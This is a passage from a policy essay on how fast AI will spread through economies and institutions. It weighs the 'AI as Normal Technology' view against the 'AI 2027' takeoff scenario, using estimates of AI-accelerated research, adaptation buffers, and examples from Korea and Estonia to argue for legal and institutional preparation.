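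Safety is one of these limits. The essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals have reason to test such tools slowly, and a more capable model would still need testing. Other delays have little to do with the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

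People often don't use the AI capabilities they already have. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Usage rose sharply only after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. US surveys show a similar lag. The time that AI saved the average user at work barely changed between early 2025 and early 2026, while the length of task that the best models could do grew more than tenfold.

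In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) says AI has barely affected everyday life so far and thinks the transformation could take a century, partly because society resists change more than it used to. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), by a historian of technology, similarly finds the way people are taking up generative AI entirely ordinary. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the good point that a slow start doesn't show that later effects will be slow too. Korean broadband also grew slowly for about a year before speeding up.

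### Why a takeoff might not wait for everyone else

The main disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the resulting models would make any list of AI's limitations irrelevant. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses its best systems for its own research for months before the public gets a weaker version, so most people haven't used the technology when it starts to change the balance of power between states.

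METR's results make the early part of this story more plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if Anthropic's progress has doubled. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve by more than twice as fast for total progress to double, and Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour:

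√9 = 3

Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up. Ideas also get harder to find, so today's figure may be about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra warns that if this acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The conclusion is sensitive to METR's estimate. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 follows if algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of normal progress. On the same assumptions, the lower estimate of 1.4 times would mean that algorithms improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which requires only about three times as much labour. That is still a large change but leaves much more room for bottlenecks.

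Anthropic's researchers have also absorbed AI quickly. They write code that computers can test, they don't need outsiders' permission to change how they work, and their mistakes usually do little harm. A hospital, a tax office or a small shop has few of these advantages. So the evidence suggests that AI can quickly change how the companies that build it work, but it is a much weaker guide to how quickly AI will change work elsewhere.

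#### Could AI do the integrating itself?

People who expect a takeoff argue that AI could speed up its own adoption. An AI as capable as a good consultant, programmer and lawyer could connect an agency's databases, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. A government could run as many copies as it could pay for the computing power to support, and so avoid the wait for engineers that Korea's households faced.

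A takeoff in AI capabilities would help most with the parts of adoption that are already quickest. Suppose an agency needs five years to move a service to AI, two for software and three for legislation, staff agreements and safety approval. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, those two years shrink to about ten weeks, but the move still takes 3.2 years. Getting it below a year would require cutting the other three years by about three-quarters. Estonian officials were slow to accept digital signatures for reasons unrelated to any shortage of software.

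However, new organisations don't have to follow old ones' procedures. Hanaro sped up Korean broadband by selling a service that Korea Telecom had reason to hold back, and an AI-based company might similarly take customers from an insurer that needs five years to reorganise. *AI 2027* goes further and imagines special economic zones where AIs build factories free of the usual rules. Such competition is much harder in courts, tax offices and hospitals, where the law decides who may do the work. Governments could change the law, but the speed of adoption would then depend on how fast legislatures act.

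The argument is strongest for effects that need few users. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in hospital software doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI. Similarly, few of the Koreans knocked offline by the Slammer worm in 2003 had done anything new that month. The share of people using AI is therefore a poor measure of how exposed a society is to such effects.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They worry less about slow economic gains than about decisions that would come quickly and be hard to reverse, such as those about new weapons or concentrated political power. They also argue that we can't always wait for better AI to solve these problems, because some decisions would come before AI was good enough to help.

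### What each side has conceded

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Until then, they expected AI to spread fairly gradually through the economy.

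They also agreed that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal. They disagree about whether a company could build it in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would need a long feedback loop with the real world, so progress would have to wait for deployment. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks how long each wave of deployment would take. Five waves, each spreading as fast as Korean broadband went from 10% to 50%, would take 7.5 years in total. At the rate for organisations in the table, they would take 13. But each wave could be much shorter if a company learned enough from a few thousand users, or if a model that is excellent at coding picked up general skills that carry over to other work.

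Both sides have revised their views. When *AI 2027* came out, the three authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the joint statement, they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. METR's report instead supports earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers its result several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* timeline.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of that sort. He still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

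METR's finding makes fast capability growth more likely, but Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow impacts already allows for that. Evidence against their forecast would have to come from institutions that usually change slowly, for example if courts or hospitals began changing their procedures within months. There is little sign of that so far.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

A government that can't be sure which side is right can still prepare for harmful uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. It proposes using adaptation alongside controls on who gets the technology, which become harder to maintain as more developers can build it. People can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or repairing the damage afterwards.

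If fraudsters use AI to imitate customers' voices, a bank could avoid the problem by no longer accepting voices as proof of identity. It could defend customers by calling back on a known number before making a large transfer, and it could repair the damage by refunding victims. Each response needs different staff and rules, so a bank that prepares only one leaves gaps.

The first AI systems with a new capability are usually expensive, and only a few companies have them. Cheaper versions follow, and eventually almost anyone can use one. In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, called the period in between an adaptation buffer. She argued that governments should use it to prepare, because they probably can't prevent the capability from eventually spreading.

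The length of the buffer depends mainly on how fast the followers move. If smaller developers normally need a year to match a leader's capability and AI makes their research twice as fast, they would need six months. If only the leader speeds up, because it keeps its best research systems to itself, a given capability reaches everyone else at about the same time as it would have otherwise. The public may then know much less about what is coming, which is partly why both camps agreed in the joint statement that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous.

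Past rollouts suggest that time to respond to a problem helps little unless someone has both the duty and the power to use it. Even with six months' notice, no authority could make most Korean organisations install the fix for the flaw that the Slammer worm exploited. Estonia's government, by contrast, could replace the weak keys in its ID cards itself.

The alternative is to give society more time to adapt by slowing capability growth. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks to using perplexity. It doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems,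 so limiting it could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. The conditions for crossing a limit also concern what developers can do, so a developer could meet them all while hospitals and banks remained unprepared, unless governments added tests of their own.

### What a government could do in advance

Korea's and Estonia's fast rollouts depended on work that began long before anyone foresaw a boom. Korea had spent two decades getting telephones into homes, and Estonia passed a digital signature law before it issued ID cards. If AI went from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year, a government that waited for clear signs would have no time for preparations like these. Governments would therefore do best to choose preparations that would be useful even without a takeoff.

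Law is probably the best place to start, because legal change took the longest in several past cases and AI can do little to speed it up. A government could decide now who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, which decisions need a human signature, and when an official may rely on a document that AI prepared. Estonia's experience suggests that the law should state what officials must accept, not only what they may accept. A legislature could also authorise rules in advance, with an end date, so that a regulator could act within weeks of a test showing that AI had gained a dangerous capability.

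Records and permissions are the next constraint. A system like Estonia's X-Road, which logs every query, would be especially valuable if AI agents began making queries on people's behalf. A country whose registers are full of errors can't fix them in a few months, however good its AI is. Korea's planned public AI services will also need accurate records and a way to manage permissions.

Agencies should plan their security on the assumption that something will fail. They can issue credentials that they can cancel and replace, keep backups off-site, and maintain a way to get help from a person. They could also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but this only works if someone can require organisations to install the fixes.

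Finally, governments need staff who can judge evidence about AI. Only Anthropic and a few METR researchers have seen the most important data behind METR's estimate. The joint statement calls for independent audits, disclosure and more technical expertise in government. Its two camps could agree on these measures because they make sense whichever camp is right about the future. Hiring and training technical staff takes years, and governments compete for them with the companies they would be checking.

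Preparing early has drawbacks. Rules written too early may fit the wrong technology, as Singapore's early plans for broadband services did, and a fallback that nobody uses still needs staff. A government can limit the first problem by writing rules about outcomes, such as who must approve an irreversible decision, rather than about how today's models work.

### When faster adoption makes absorption harder

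Adopting AI faster often helps society absorb it. People learn what a tool gets wrong by using it, and the joint statement argues that spreading AI through the economy can help defenders respond to new threats.

Problems arise when people adopt AI much faster than the institutions that deal with them. Suppose an office can check 1,000 benefit claims a week and receives 900. If AI agents make applying so easy that claims rise by half, the office receives 1,350 a week and falls behind by 350 each week. After a year it has a backlog of 18,200 claims, more than four months of work, even though every claimant is better off applying. The office could use AI to check claims faster, but it would first have to establish that the AI's decisions were reliable and lawful.

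Early adoption can also make a mistake hard to undo, as happened in Korea once thousands of organisations held copies of people's resident numbers. If businesses give AI agents broad access to customers' accounts today because that's the easiest way to make the agents work, that access may be just as hard to take away later. Relying on a few models is also risky, because a single flaw could affect banks, hospitals and ministries on the same day.

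Acemoglu and Lensman formalize the case for caution by modeling a technology that raises productivity but may do serious social damage, which society learns about only over time. They find that adoption should be gradual at first and then speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because a mistake would do more harm and there is more to gain by learning first. In their model, companies that don't bear the damage themselves adopt too quickly.

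A government can't use the model to find out how large the damage would be, and the damage surely differs between uses. A student whose AI tutor explains something badly can ask again or check a textbook, so there is little reason to slow that kind of adoption. A hospital that lets an agent change prescriptions, or a grid operator that lets one switch off power lines, can't undo every error. A single adoption target for all of them would push the riskiest uses forward as fast as the safest.
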